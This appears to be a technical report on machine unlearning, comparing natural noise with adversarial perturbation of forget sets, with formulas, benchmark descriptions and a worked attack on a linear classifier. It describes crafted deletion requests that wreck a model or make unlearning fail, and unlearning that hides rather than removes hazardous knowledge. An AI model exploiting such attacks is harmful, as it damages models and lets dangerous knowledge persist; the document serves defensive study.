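# Natural Noise and Adversarial Perturbation as Tests of Machine Unlearning

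## How unlearning uses forget data, and how that data can be wrong

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned from certain data. The model's operator gives an unlearning algorithm a forget set, the data the model should forget, and usually a retain set, data on which the model's performance should not change. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that training produced.

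People want unlearning for different reasons, and the oldest is privacy. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets individuals demand the deletion of their personal data, but deleting a row from a database does not remove it from a model that has memorised it. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, point to the chatbot Iruda, which in 2021 produced real people's home addresses and bank account numbers and drew a lawsuit. Copyright is another reason. Authors have sued over books in training data, and Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, built part of a benchmark around a request to remove the Harry Potter novels. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wanted to remove knowledge that helps with biological or cyber attacks from a model before its public release, so that a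 user who gets past the model's refusals still can't obtain that knowledge.

A person who asks for their private data to be deleted can, at least in principle, point to particular records, but nobody can point to all the text from which a model learned a hazardous subject such as virology. For this reason, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning. They also doubt that deleting knowledge can reliably control what a model can do, since the model may rebuild a capability from harmless pieces.

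The ideal way to unlearn is to discard the model and train a new one on only the retain set. Lee and colleagues define success as scoring about the same as this retrained model on any measure. Retraining is usually impractical. It takes as much compute as the original training and, as Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *Unlearn and Burn*, requires keeping a full copy of the training data. Operators also can't always save up requests and retrain once, because Lee and colleagues read the GDPR as requiring each request to be met within 30 days. Two requests that arrive 31 days apart would therefore need two rounds of retraining.

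This is why people use approximate methods, which take less compute. The crudest one in *The Unseen Threat* (2026) adds random noise to all the weights. Enough noise will remove the influence of any training example, but it will also remove everything else the model learned, so a usable method has to target the influence of the examples to be forgotten.

### The common objective and three methods

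Most methods for language models aim by minimising a sum of two terms, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, write as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \ell_f(\theta;\mathcal{D}_f)+\gamma\,\ell_r(\theta;\mathcal{D}_r).$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\mathcal{D}_f$ is the forget set and $\mathcal{D}_r$ is the retain set. The forget loss $\ell_f$ decreases as the model gets worse on the forget set, and the retain loss $\ell_r$ decreases as the model does better on the retain set or stays closer to its original behavior there. The coefficient $\gamma\geq 0$ weights the retain loss relative to the forget loss, and at $\gamma=0$ nothing in the objective preserves the model's behavior outside the forget set.

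The formula has no term for the knowledge the operator wants to remove. The algorithm has only the text in $\mathcal{D}_f$ and computes its updates from that text. If the text represents the knowledge poorly, nothing in the formula corrects the error.

Gradient ascent (GA) is the simplest choice of forget loss. Ordinary training raises the probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ that the model assigns to the right continuation $y$ of a prompt $x$. GA runs the same procedure backwards on the forget set, minimising

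$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The objective is to make the text in the forget set as improbable as possible. The hope is that raising the loss on this text reverses the training that taught it to the model. Jang and colleagues tried this on language models of up to 2.7 billion parameters and found that a few updates were enough, with little or no harm to other abilities.

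One problem with GA is that the logarithm of a probability has no lower bound. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses a small classifier to show the consequences. Once the model has stopped predicting a forget-set label, the gradient on that example does not shrink, so each further step moves the weights about as far as the last. The model first moves towards the retrained model, then past it, and eventually writes gibberish, which the paper calls catastrophic collapse. This is consistent with the earlier result, which came from only a few steps, but it means that GA depends heavily on when it is stopped. Adding a retain term helps. With the ordinary training loss on $\mathcal{D}_r$ and $\gamma=1$, the method is called gradient difference. Another variant penalises any change in the model's predictions on retain data.

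Negative preference optimization (NPO), the repair that Zhang and colleagues proposed, borrows from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO treats every forget-set answer as a rejected answer and leaves out the preferred one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta)=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

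where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning and $\beta>0$ is a setting. The fraction, call it $r$, starts at 1 and falls as the model forgets. Because of the added 1 inside the logarithm, the loss can never drop below zero. Differentiating shows what this buys: the gradient is GA's gradient multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, which equals 1 at the start and goes to 0 as $r$ does. So the push on an example fades once the model has forgotten it. How soon depends on $\beta$. At 0.1, the value Lee and colleagues use, the multiplier is still about 0.18 when $r$ has reached one ten-billionth. That sounds extreme, but for an answer of fifty tokens (words or pieces of words) it takes a fall in probability of only a little over a third per token. As $\beta$ approaches 0 the multiplier stays at 1, and NPO becomes GA again.

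Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced together with their benchmark, leaves the output probabilities alone and works on the activations, the vectors of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it reads. Write $M_\theta(t)$ for the activations at one chosen layer on token $t$, $M_{\theta_0}(t)$ for the same thing in the original model, and $L$ for the number of tokens in a passage. Then

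$$\ell_f=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_f}\Big[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert M_\theta(t)-c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2\Big],\qquad \ell_r=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_r}\Big[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert M_\theta(t)-M_{\theta_0}(t)\rVert_2^2\Big].$$

The vector $\mathbf{u}$ points in a random direction, drawn once and then fixed, and $c$ sets its length. On forget data, the model learns to produce this meaningless vector in place of its usual activations, so the later layers receive little useful information. On retain data, it learns to keep its activations as they were. Li and colleagues update only three layers. They acknowledge that RMU may obfuscate knowledge more than it removes it. Consistent with this, Barez and colleagues cite a later finding that much of the effect comes from noise that enters the model's activations once the model detects a harmful context.

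The RMU forget loss sums over every token in the passage without distinguishing the words that carry dangerous information, so "the" and "of" count as much as the name of a pathogen.

### What evaluators measure

The success of unlearning depends on forgetting efficacy, which is how far the targeted knowledge is gone, and retained utility, which is how well the model still does everything else. Reporting one without the other is nearly useless. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "I don't know" to every question, which in a sense forgets perfectly. Three benchmarks measure these quantities, but their methods are not interchangeable.

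WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing scores about 25%, and good unlearning lowers the score towards that figure. Zephyr-7B, for example, answers 63.7% of the biology questions correctly before unlearning and 31.2% after RMU. The forget set is a collection of PubMed research papers for biology and a filtered crawl of GitHub for cybersecurity, and does not include the questions themselves. The retain set is Wikitext, a corpus of general encyclopedia text. Utility is measured on MMLU, a broad set of academic multiple-choice questions. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses this setup, so new results remain comparable with old ones.

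An average over MMLU can hide large drops in individual subjects. In Li and colleagues' own tests, RMU barely changed the overall score, but accuracy fell steeply on virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the forget set. These drops would presumably affect users such as biology students and network administrators.

MUSE-Books asks a model to forget the Harry Potter novels while keeping what fan-wiki pages report about them. Lee and colleagues measure forgetting in three ways:

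- VerbMem: give the model the opening of a passage and score how closely its continuation matches the real one.
- KnowMem: ask questions about the books and score the answers against the true ones. The same score on the fan-wiki material serves as the measure of utility, where higher is better.
- PrivLeak: test whether an outsider could tell that the books were in the training data at all.

The last of these needs a formula. An outsider can guess whether a model trained on a text from how unsurprising the model finds it. AUC is the standard score for such guessing, and 0.5 means the outsider does no better than a coin. PrivLeak compares the unlearned model with the retrained one:

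$$\text{PrivLeak}=\frac{\text{AUC}(f_{\text{unlearn}})-\text{AUC}(f_{\text{retrain}})}{\text{AUC}(f_{\text{retrain}})}.$$

The target value is zero. A large negative value means the books still look like training data. A large positive value means they look even less like training data than text the model has never seen, which also reveals the deletion. An unlearning method can therefore score badly on this measure, unlike the other two, by forgetting too much.

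TOFU, by Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, avoids real people and real books. The language model GPT-4 invented 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. The researchers train a model on all of them and then ask it to forget 1%, 5% or 10%. Because the authors exist nowhere else, training a second model without the forgotten ones is cheap, and it gives an exact standard of comparison. For each forget-set question the evaluator divides the average probability of several false answers by the probability of a paraphrased true one. A statistical test then compares the spread of these ratios in the two models. Forget quality is the p-value of that test, and a high value means the test cannot tell the unlearned model from one that never saw the authors. Some caution is in order on the smallest split, which has only 40 questions, since any such test finds it harder to tell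 two models apart with less data. Utility is a harmonic mean of nine scores, so a single score near zero drags the whole figure down. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for language models. (Its false answers go by the name "perturbed answers" in the benchmark, a use of the word that has nothing to do with the perturbations discussed here.)

### Accident and attack

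Maini and colleagues acknowledge that TOFU leaves out the first step of real unlearning, which is to find the right forget set before running an effective algorithm on it. TOFU supplies the forget set, as do most published tests. In practice, the forget set has to be collected, and it can be altered before the algorithm uses it.

Some of these errors are accidental. Wang and colleagues describe an operator who holds only fragments of the sensitive text because no one may disclose the rest. Another has only a rough description of what to remove, and asks a language model to write suitable passages. If that model watermarks its output, meaning it skews its choice of words so that software can later recognise the text as machine-written, the forget set carries the watermark too. Errors do more harm in small requests because there is less data to average them out. In *RULER* (2026), which concerns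 ways to verify unlearning, one score varied about seven times as much between forget sets of a dozen examples or fewer as between sets of a thousand or more. A request from a single person may well be that small.

Someone may also submit bad forget data on purpose, since outsiders supply the forget set when they make a deletion request. Huang and colleagues observe that unlearning algorithms are designed on the assumption that these examples were in the training data. Operators rarely check this. A hostile user can therefore submit examples built to damage the model or, in principle, examples built to make the unlearning fail, so that the model keeps the knowledge.

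A natural perturbation is a change to data that results from an ordinary process and is not intended to affect the outcome. An adversarial perturbation is a change that someone chooses, within stated limits, to make the outcome as bad as possible. These limits, called the perturbation budget, might cap the share of words changed or the distance in pixel values.

TOFU includes the sentence "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." If a bad scan loses three of its ten words, the operator might receive "Carmen Montenegro … writes in … genre … Historical Fiction". This loss is a natural perturbation. The author and the genre happen to survive, so unlearning on this text would probably go much as it would have on the original.

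An attacker who can also blank three of the ten words has 120 ways to do it. The attacker simulates the unlearning on each version, measures the damage to the model, and submits the most damaging one. That version might be "… … predominantly writes in the genre of … Fiction", which no longer mentions Carmen Montenegro, so the algorithm tries to unlearn everyday English instead. The scanner could have produced the same string, with a chance of one in 120. The same text is therefore a natural perturbation when it comes from the scanner and an adversarial one when it comes from the attacker.

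So inspecting the data does not settle whether it contains natural noise or adversarial perturbation. At the strongest watermark setting that Wang and colleagues tried, a sentence about peptides came out as broken English that kept repeating the word "job". This looks like sabotage, but it is natural noise, because whoever designed the watermark wanted to trace text, not to influence unlearning. Even a deliberate change is natural in this sense if the person making it was not aiming at the result of the unlearning. By contrast, Huang and colleagues' hostile requests use images that look much like legitimate ones.

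### Three places where a change can enter

All of this concerns the forget set before unlearning begins. Changes can also come in afterwards, through the questions that users put to the unlearned model or through its weights. Either kind of perturbation can occur at each point:

| Where the change enters | Natural | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Forget set, before unlearning | A passage with random words missing | A deletion request optimised to wreck the model |
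| Questions, after unlearning | A harmless question that happens to contain a word from the forget set | A prompt, found by search, that draws out the forgotten answer |
| Weights, after unlearning | Routine further training on unrelated data | Further training meant to bring the knowledge back |

These are six separate properties, and researchers call resistance to any of them "robustness". Barez and colleagues' criteria for evaluating unlearning include robustness against attacks that extract or detect training data and robustness against relearning. Both concern the finished model, and neither covers a faulty forget set. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) discusses recovery attacks and worst-case changes to the weights, and adds "retain-robustness", which corresponds to the harmless question in the middle row of the table. Wang and colleagues corrupt only the forget set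 and then test the model on clean questions, so that any change in the score comes from the corrupted data.

Papers use "robust" in different senses when they describe RMU. Li and colleagues call it robust because an automated search for jailbreaking prompts failed to extract hazardous knowledge in an experiment with one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. Wang and colleagues call it robust because it still worked when the forget set had words missing or had been rewritten. Barez and colleagues list it as not robust because an adversary can undo it with further training. All three can be right, since each describes a different cell of the table.

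## Stating the claim: average case or worst case

A claim that an unlearning method is robust to a faulty forget set can mean that the method works on average when ordinary noise alters the data. It can also mean that the method works under any change an attacker makes to the data within some limit. The second claim is much stronger, and testing the first does little to support it.

To write both down, list every number in the clean forget set (every pixel value, say) as one long vector $z$ with $D$ entries. A perturbation $\delta$ is another vector of that length, and the operator unlearns on $z+\delta$ in place of $z$. Let $H(\delta)$ be the resulting harm. It could be the unlearned model's error rate on the retain set, or the share of the targeted knowledge that survives. Then the two claims are that one or the other of these quantities is small:

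$$A=\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\nu}\big[H(\delta)\big],\qquad W=\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}H(\delta).$$

$A$ is the average harm when the noise follows a distribution $\nu$, and $W$ is the greatest harm a change within the budget $\varepsilon$ can cause.

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) defines the same pair for a trained classifier whose inputs change. In unlearning, the change is made to the forget set, so it alters the model itself. Each computation of $H$ requires running the unlearning algorithm and testing the resulting model. Estimating $A$ takes a modest number of these runs, but finding $W$ requires a search over possible changes.

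An average-case claim must specify $\nu$, because a result for missing words may not hold for watermarks. A worst-case claim must specify how it measures the size of a change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, includes both the measure of distance and the radius in its definition of an adversarial example. A cap on the change to any one pixel and a cap on the total length of the change allow different attacks, so "robust to perturbations of size 0.1" is meaningless unless one specifies which cap applies.

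### Why a low average does not bound the maximum

The Carmen Montenegro sentence has 120 versions with three words blanked. Suppose one of them destroys the model (harm 1) and the other 119 do nothing (harm 0). A scanner that blanks three words at random then causes an average harm of 1/120, or about 0.8%, while an attacker who picks the harmful version causes a harm of 1.

In this case, the average puts a weak limit on the maximum. If harm is never negative and all $K$ versions are equally likely, the maximum is at most $K$ times the average. But $K$ is about $2.9\times10^{25}$ when a passage of 100 words loses 30, and nobody could measure an average precisely enough for that bound to be useful. When pixel values vary continuously, there is no such bound.

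A low average limits how often serious harm occurs. By Markov's inequality, if the average harm is $A$, the share of noise draws that do harm of at least $t$ is at most $A/t$. For example, if the average harm is 1%, at most 2% of draws do harm of 50% or more. That may be good enough for an operator who only has to worry about scanners and file compression, but an attacker will search for the harmful draws.

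Some testers report the worst of $N$ random draws, which lies between the two. It is easy to mistake for $W$ because both are maxima. If a share $p$ of perturbations is harmful, the probability that $N$ draws include at least one harmful perturbation is $1-(1-p)^N$. With 3,000 draws, this probability is 95% if one perturbation in a thousand is harmful, but 0.3% if one in a million is.

So the worst of $N$ draws estimates a high quantile of the harm. Robey and colleagues define this quantile, for a tolerance $\rho$, as the smallest level that the harm exceeds on at most a fraction $\rho$ of perturbations. They train classifiers to minimize this quantile instead of the true maximum, arguing that a few rare perturbations cause most of the drawbacks of worst-case training. This is reasonable when perturbations arise by chance, but the quantile is a poor measure of the harm an attacker can do,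 because an attacker will choose one of the rare perturbations that the tolerance excludes.

Huang and colleagues give an example of how far apart the average and the worst of $N$ can be. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and drew 3,000 random forget sets of ten genuine training images each. An ordinary forget set left the model with an error of 3.8% on the retain set after gradient ascent. The worst of the 3,000 left it with 30.9%, although nobody had altered a single pixel. Their directed search for harmful images, with forget sets of the same size, cost the model about 90 percentage points of accuracy. (The comparison isn't quite fair to random drawing, since the directed search could also change the pixels.)

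### The square root of D

How much worse is the worst perturbation than a typical random one of equal length? For a smooth $H$ and a small $\delta$,

$$H(\delta)\approx H(0)+g\cdot\delta,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the harm with respect to the forget data. The attacker does best by pointing $\delta$ along $g$, which adds $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert$ to the harm. A random $\delta$ of length $\varepsilon$ spreads itself evenly, on average, over $D$ perpendicular directions, and only one of these is the direction of $g$. Its squared component along $g$ therefore averages $\varepsilon^2/D$, and the typical change in harm is $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert/\sqrt{D}$. The ratio of the two is $\sqrt{D}$.

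A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three color values each. Twenty images give $D=61{,}440$, so the worst direction does about 248 times the harm of a typical random one.

Taking the worst of many random draws barely narrows this gap. The most harmful of 3,000 random directions does about 3.5 times the harm of a typical draw, but only 1.4% of the worst-case harm. A random direction that does even half the worst-case harm turns up less than once in $10^{3800}$ draws.

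Random noise is also as likely to reduce the harm slightly as to increase it. With symmetric noise, the average change is zero to first order, so any average harm the test detects must come from the curvature of $H$. An attacker mostly exploits the slope of $H$. A noise test can therefore detect no average harm for a method even when that slope is very steep.

The factor of 248 assumes that the budget limits the total length of the change. If the budget limits each pixel separately, the attacker moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction, which adds $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$. *From Approximation to Emergence* derives this result for attacks on inputs. Random moves of the same size in each pixel typically add $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert$. The ratio of the two is still $\sqrt{D}$ if all pixels matter equally, about 198 for 20 images if the entries of $g$ follow a bell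 curve, and 1 if only one pixel matters.

Two other assumptions are questionable. The first is that the noise and the attack have equal length. Natural noise can be much longer than a discreet attack, and noise 248 times as long would typically do as much harm. The second is that noise has no preferred direction, which is false of most real noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested an image classifier on photographs with heavy random noise. It got 57% right when they added the noise in memory, but only 10% right on published copies that had also gone through JPEG compression, which wasn't designed to fool a classifier and made a difference people can barely see. The square root of $D$ is a good first estimate of the gap for pixel noise, but it doesn't show that every natural process does little harm.

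A bound on the slope of $H$ would rule out such surprises. If $H$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of length everywhere within the budget, then $W\le H(0)+L\varepsilon$. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves the corresponding bound for the loss of a trained model. Measuring the slope at random points does not establish $L$, because the slope could be steeper elsewhere within the budget. For unlearning, $L$ would also have to hold through every update of the run.

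### A worked example with a linear classifier

The first-order argument holds only for small changes. In their Theorem C.1, Huang and colleagues also analyse a classifier simple enough that one can trace the full effect of a large change.

Each record is a vector $x$ of $d$ random numbers with a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$. The numbers have variance $1/d$, so each record has length close to 1 and any two records are nearly perpendicular. The classifier is a single vector, the sum of the labelled records:

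$$\hat h=\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i x_i.$$

The classifier assigns a record $x$ the sign of $\hat h\cdot x$. To unlearn some records, the algorithm subtracts their terms $y_jx_j$ from the sum. The result is exactly the vector that training on the retain set alone would have produced, so the algorithm is perfect by the usual standard.

The following example applies the theorem in dimension $d=10^8$, with $n=1{,}000$ training records, $m=80$ records to forget, and a budget that lets an attacker move each forgotten record by a distance of $\varepsilon=0.5$. The dimension is this large because the proof requires the number of records to stay well below $\sqrt d$, which is 10,000 here.

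The margin of a retained record is $y_i\,(h\cdot x_i)$, where $h$ is the classifier after unlearning. It is positive when the classifier gets the record right. With an unaltered forget set, the record's own term in the sum contributes $x_i\cdot x_i\approx1$. Each of the other 919 retained records contributes an overlap of about $1/\sqrt d=0.0001$ with a random sign, and together these come to about 0.003. So the margin is very close to 1.

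If we add random noise of length 0.5 to each of the 80 forgotten records, the algorithm subtracts the noise along with the records. The 80 noise vectors point in unrelated directions, so their sum has a length of only $0.5\sqrt{80}\approx4.5$, and its overlap with any given retained record is about $4.5/\sqrt d$. The margin moves by about 0.0004.

The attacker instead replaces each forgotten record $x_j$ with

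$$x_j'=x_j+\varepsilon\,y_j\,\frac{\hat h}{\lVert\hat h\rVert}.$$

When the algorithm subtracts $y_jx_j'$, it removes the record as it should, plus an extra piece $\varepsilon\hat h/\lVert\hat h\rVert$. The label has dropped out, because $y_j^2=1$. All 80 extra pieces therefore point the same way, and they add up to a vector of length $80\times0.5=40$ along $\hat h$. Since $\hat h$ is a sum of 1,000 nearly perpendicular vectors of length 1, its own length is about $\sqrt{1000}\approx31.6$. Each retained record has a margin of about 1 under $\hat h$, and so a margin of about $1/31.6$ under the unit vector $\hat h/\lVert\hat h\rVert$. The margin after unlearning is

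$$1-\frac{m\varepsilon}{\sqrt n}=1-\frac{80\times0.5}{\sqrt{1000}}=1-1.265=-0.265.$$

This holds for every retained record, so the classifier gets all 920 of them wrong. In fact 64 altered records would have been enough.

The attack works because it moves each forgotten record further into its own class. The original classifier gives an ordinary record a margin of 1 and an altered one a margin of nearly 17. Subtracting the altered records removes the classifier's ability to tell the classes apart. The attacker needs to know $\hat h$ and the records to be forgotten, but nothing about the retained ones.

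An attacker who does know one retained record $x_i$, and wants only that record misclassified, needs to change much less. Shifting a forgotten record by 0.5 along $x_i$, with the sign chosen as before, lowers the margin of $x_i$ by 0.5. Altering three forgotten records this way brings that margin to $1-1.5=-0.5$ and barely changes the margins of the other retained records.

| Change to the forget set | Margin of retained records |
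|---|---|
| None | About 1 |
| Random noise of length 0.5 in all 80 records | About 1, moved by about 0.0004 |
| Shift of 0.5 along $\hat h$ in all 80 records | About −0.265 for every record |
| Shift of 0.5 along one retained record, in three records | About −0.5 for that record, about 1 for the rest |

The random-noise and single-record figures are this report's calculations from the same setup, not results from the paper. If all 80 forgotten records shift towards one retained record, its margin falls by 40, which is about 89,000 times the effect of random noise. This agrees with the square-root rule, since $D=80\times10^8$ and $\sqrt{D}$ is about 89,000. The attack on the whole retain set has only about 2,800 times the effect of random noise, because it has to spread its effect over 1,000 records.

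If harm means the error rate on the retain set, then $A$ is practically zero and $W$ is 100%. Random noise would have to be more than 2,000 times as long to typically move a margin by 1, and noise of that length would completely obscure the records.

The paper's proof ends by writing the final vector as a negative multiple of $\hat h$, which is only approximately true. With the sizes above, the vector is $-0.265\,\hat h$ minus the sum of the forgotten records' terms. That sum is nearly perpendicular to every retained record, so the conclusion about the retain set still holds. But it affects the forgotten records, whose margins end up near −1.265, when correct unlearning would have left them near 0.

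Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this example gives no specific insight into their experiments on neural networks. The classifier has too few records for its number of dimensions to do well on new data, so nobody would deploy it. The attack also depends on the combined effect of many altered records. In their experiments, by contrast, the unlearning algorithm averages over the forget set, and an attack with ten images did severe damage. They suspect that neural networks fail through a different mechanism, in which a small change to the pixels causes a large change in the gradient. The linear model doesn't amplify changes this way, because a shift of 0.5 in a record changes the update by exactly 0.5. The example does show that even unlearning that matches retraining perfectly on clean data can pass every noise test and fail completely against an attacker.

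### When noise does predict the worst case

Under some conditions, a noise test does provide information about attacks. Researchers have worked out these conditions mainly for the inputs to a trained classifier, so each result needs to be checked before it is applied to an entire unlearning run.

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves that, for a linear classifier in $d$ dimensions, the random noise needed to flip the answer is about $\sqrt d$ times as long as the shortest change that flips it. The paper extends this result to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundary, the surface where the answer changes, is nearly flat. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) finds the same scaling for other kinds of random noise. When the rule holds, a tester can estimate the size of the smallest successful attack by measuring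 how much noise a classifier tolerates and dividing by $\sqrt d$.

Fawzi and colleagues also cover attackers who can choose freely only among $m$ randomly drawn directions. Such an attack must be $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the worst-case one, so an attacker who controls 1% of the directions needs a perturbation only ten times as long as the best possible one. In tests on four image networks, with $m$ as low as 1% of $d$, the measured lengths averaged within 10% of the prediction. For 20 CIFAR-10 images, 1% is about 614 directions, and by the same first-order reasoning an attacker who controls them still does about 25 times as much harm as random noise. Restricting what a requester can change therefore helps less than one might hope.

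The assumption that the boundary is flat is the weak point when the argument is applied to unlearning. Even for ordinary classifiers, the researchers could not measure the curvature directly and relied on two-dimensional slices, which looked nearly flat. In unlearning, the boundary separates forget sets that leave the model working from forget sets that break it. This boundary may well be close to flat after a single small update, but there is much less reason to expect that after hundreds of updates, each starting from weights that the previous one changed.

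Ford and colleagues reason from the error rate. If a linear classifier gets a share $\mu$ of noisy copies of an image wrong, where the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each pixel value, then the nearest error lies at distance

$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\sigma=0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the distance is 0.23. The noise itself has a typical length of 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image, so there is an error more than 20 times closer than the noisy copies. Most images they tested on several neural networks came close to this prediction. One exception was a network trained against attacks on handwritten digits, which resisted small attacks better without doing any better in noise.

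Part of the argument does not need linearity. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about the geometry of Gaussian noise, implies that if a share $\mu$ of noisy points (below one half) are errors, then at least half of all noisy points lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. This holds for any set of errors, so it also applies to unlearning. The 20-image forget set can be treated as one point in 61,440 dimensions, which counts as an error if unlearning on it breaks the model by some fixed criterion. If 1% of noisy forget sets break the model, then at least half of all noisy forget sets lie within $2.33\sigma$ of one that does, a small distance compared with the noise's length of about $248\sigma$. A method that fails a noise test even occasionally is therefore highly vulnerable to an attacker.

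A tester learns far less when the model passes. If none of 3,000 noisy forget sets breaks the model, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Even if the boundary is perfectly flat, this guarantees only that the nearest failure is at least $3.1\sigma$ away, about one eightieth of the length of the noise. If the boundary is not flat, it guarantees nothing about the distance. Ford and colleagues therefore recommend noise as a sanity check. None of the failed adversarial defenses they examined had improved robustness to noise either, so this simple test would have exposed them.

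### Turning noise into a guarantee

Randomized smoothing gets a guarantee out of noise by changing the model. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier $f$ and build a new one, $g$. Given an input $x$, $g$ runs $f$ on many copies of $x$ with Gaussian noise added and returns the most common answer. If the most common answer has a probability of at least $p_A$ and every other answer at most $p_B$, then no change to $x$ shorter than

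$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the answer of $g$. If 99% of the noisy copies get one answer and the rest get another, $R$ is $2.33\sigma$.

This is consistent with the point that an average does not bound a maximum, because the guarantee covers only $g$, whose answers are averages over noise. A small change to the input moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, and most of the cloud stays where it was, so the vote cannot change suddenly. The original $f$ may still have an error right next to $x$, so an operator who tests $f$ with noise and then deploys $f$ gets no guarantee.

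The theorem assumes nothing about $f$, so $f$ can include training. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) treats training and prediction as a single function of the training data and the test input. *RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) does the same. It adds noise to the training set many times, trains a model on each noisy copy, and takes a vote over their predictions. The result stays the same as long as the length of the attacker's changes, measured over all records together, is below a certified radius.

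The same construction would work for unlearning. The operator would run the unlearning algorithm on many noisy copies of the forget set and keep all the resulting models as a committee. Each model takes one unlearning run, which needs less compute than the full training run that Weber and colleagues require and acknowledge to be computationally demanding. But by the formula of Cohen and colleagues, a thousand models that all agree certify a radius of about $2.5\sigma$ at 99.9% confidence, and reaching $4\sigma$ takes on the order of 100,000. That many runs might be feasible for a small image classifier but hardly for a large language model.

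Text poses another difficulty, since one cannot add Gaussian noise to words. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combines several kinds of randomness, including training on random subsets of the records, which needs no arithmetic on the data. The framework sets separate limits on how many training records the attacker alters and on how much each record, its label, and the test input can change. The attacker may replace records but may not add or delete any. If applied to a forget set, the framework would therefore cover a request in which some records had been altered, but not one to which extra records had been added.

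Smoothing also cannot make a fragile method robust. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing a two-class linear classifier returns the same classifier and certifies its true distance to the boundary. In the worked example above, the answer for a retained record depends linearly on the forget data, so smoothing changes nothing. The certified radius is correct, but it is only $1/\sqrt{80}\approx0.11$ in total length, far less than the 4.5 total length of the attacker's 80 shifts.

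*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) certifies a run without noise or voting. It follows training step by step and computes limits on all the weights that any allowed change to the data could produce. If every model within these limits gives the same answer, no allowed attack can change that answer. The guarantee applies to the actual model instead of a committee, but the limits can be so wide that the method fails to certify a safe model. Since the method handles gradient-based training in general, it might extend to unlearning by gradient ascent on altered data. The paper's own unlearning guarantees, however, concern how a model's behavior can change when records are removed from its training data.

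"Certified unlearning" usually refers to another guarantee, that the unlearned model is statistically close to a retrained one. This doesn't guarantee that the two models agree on every input. *The Unseen Threat* finds that adversarially chosen inputs can reliably distinguish them even when the unlearning is certified in this sense.

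## Testing with natural noise: missing, rewritten and watermarked text

In October 2025, Wang and colleagues published what they describe as the first study of language-model unlearning on noisy forget sets. They altered a forget set in ways that ordinary handling might, ran the unlearning algorithm on the altered copy, and compared the result with unlearning on the original. They left the retain set and the test questions clean. This comparison is a test of the average-case claim.

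They conclude that unlearning is surprisingly robust to such noise. Their results support this well on one of their two benchmarks, but on the other, whether they support it depends on which score is used.

### Making the noise

For masking, Wang and colleagues blank a fixed share of the tokens in every passage, at random positions. For rewriting, the model that is about to undergo unlearning paraphrases each passage, under instructions to keep the meaning and improve the clarity. The watermarked sets are also paraphrases, but the model writes them with a watermarking scheme switched on. (For images, the counterpart would be something like JPEG compression.)

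For each token, the KGW scheme uses a hash of the previous token to split the vocabulary into two lists, then adds a constant $\delta$, the watermark's strength, to the raw scores of all the tokens on one list. This multiplies the odds of a favored token over an unfavored one by $e^\delta$, which is about 7 at strength 2, 55 at strength 4 and 403 at strength 6. The bias at strength 6 is large enough to make the text incoherent. SynthID leaves the scores unchanged and instead draws candidate tokens from the model's own distribution, then chooses among them in a knockout tournament that depends on a secret key. More rounds give a stronger watermark, usually with less damage to the prose than KGW causes.

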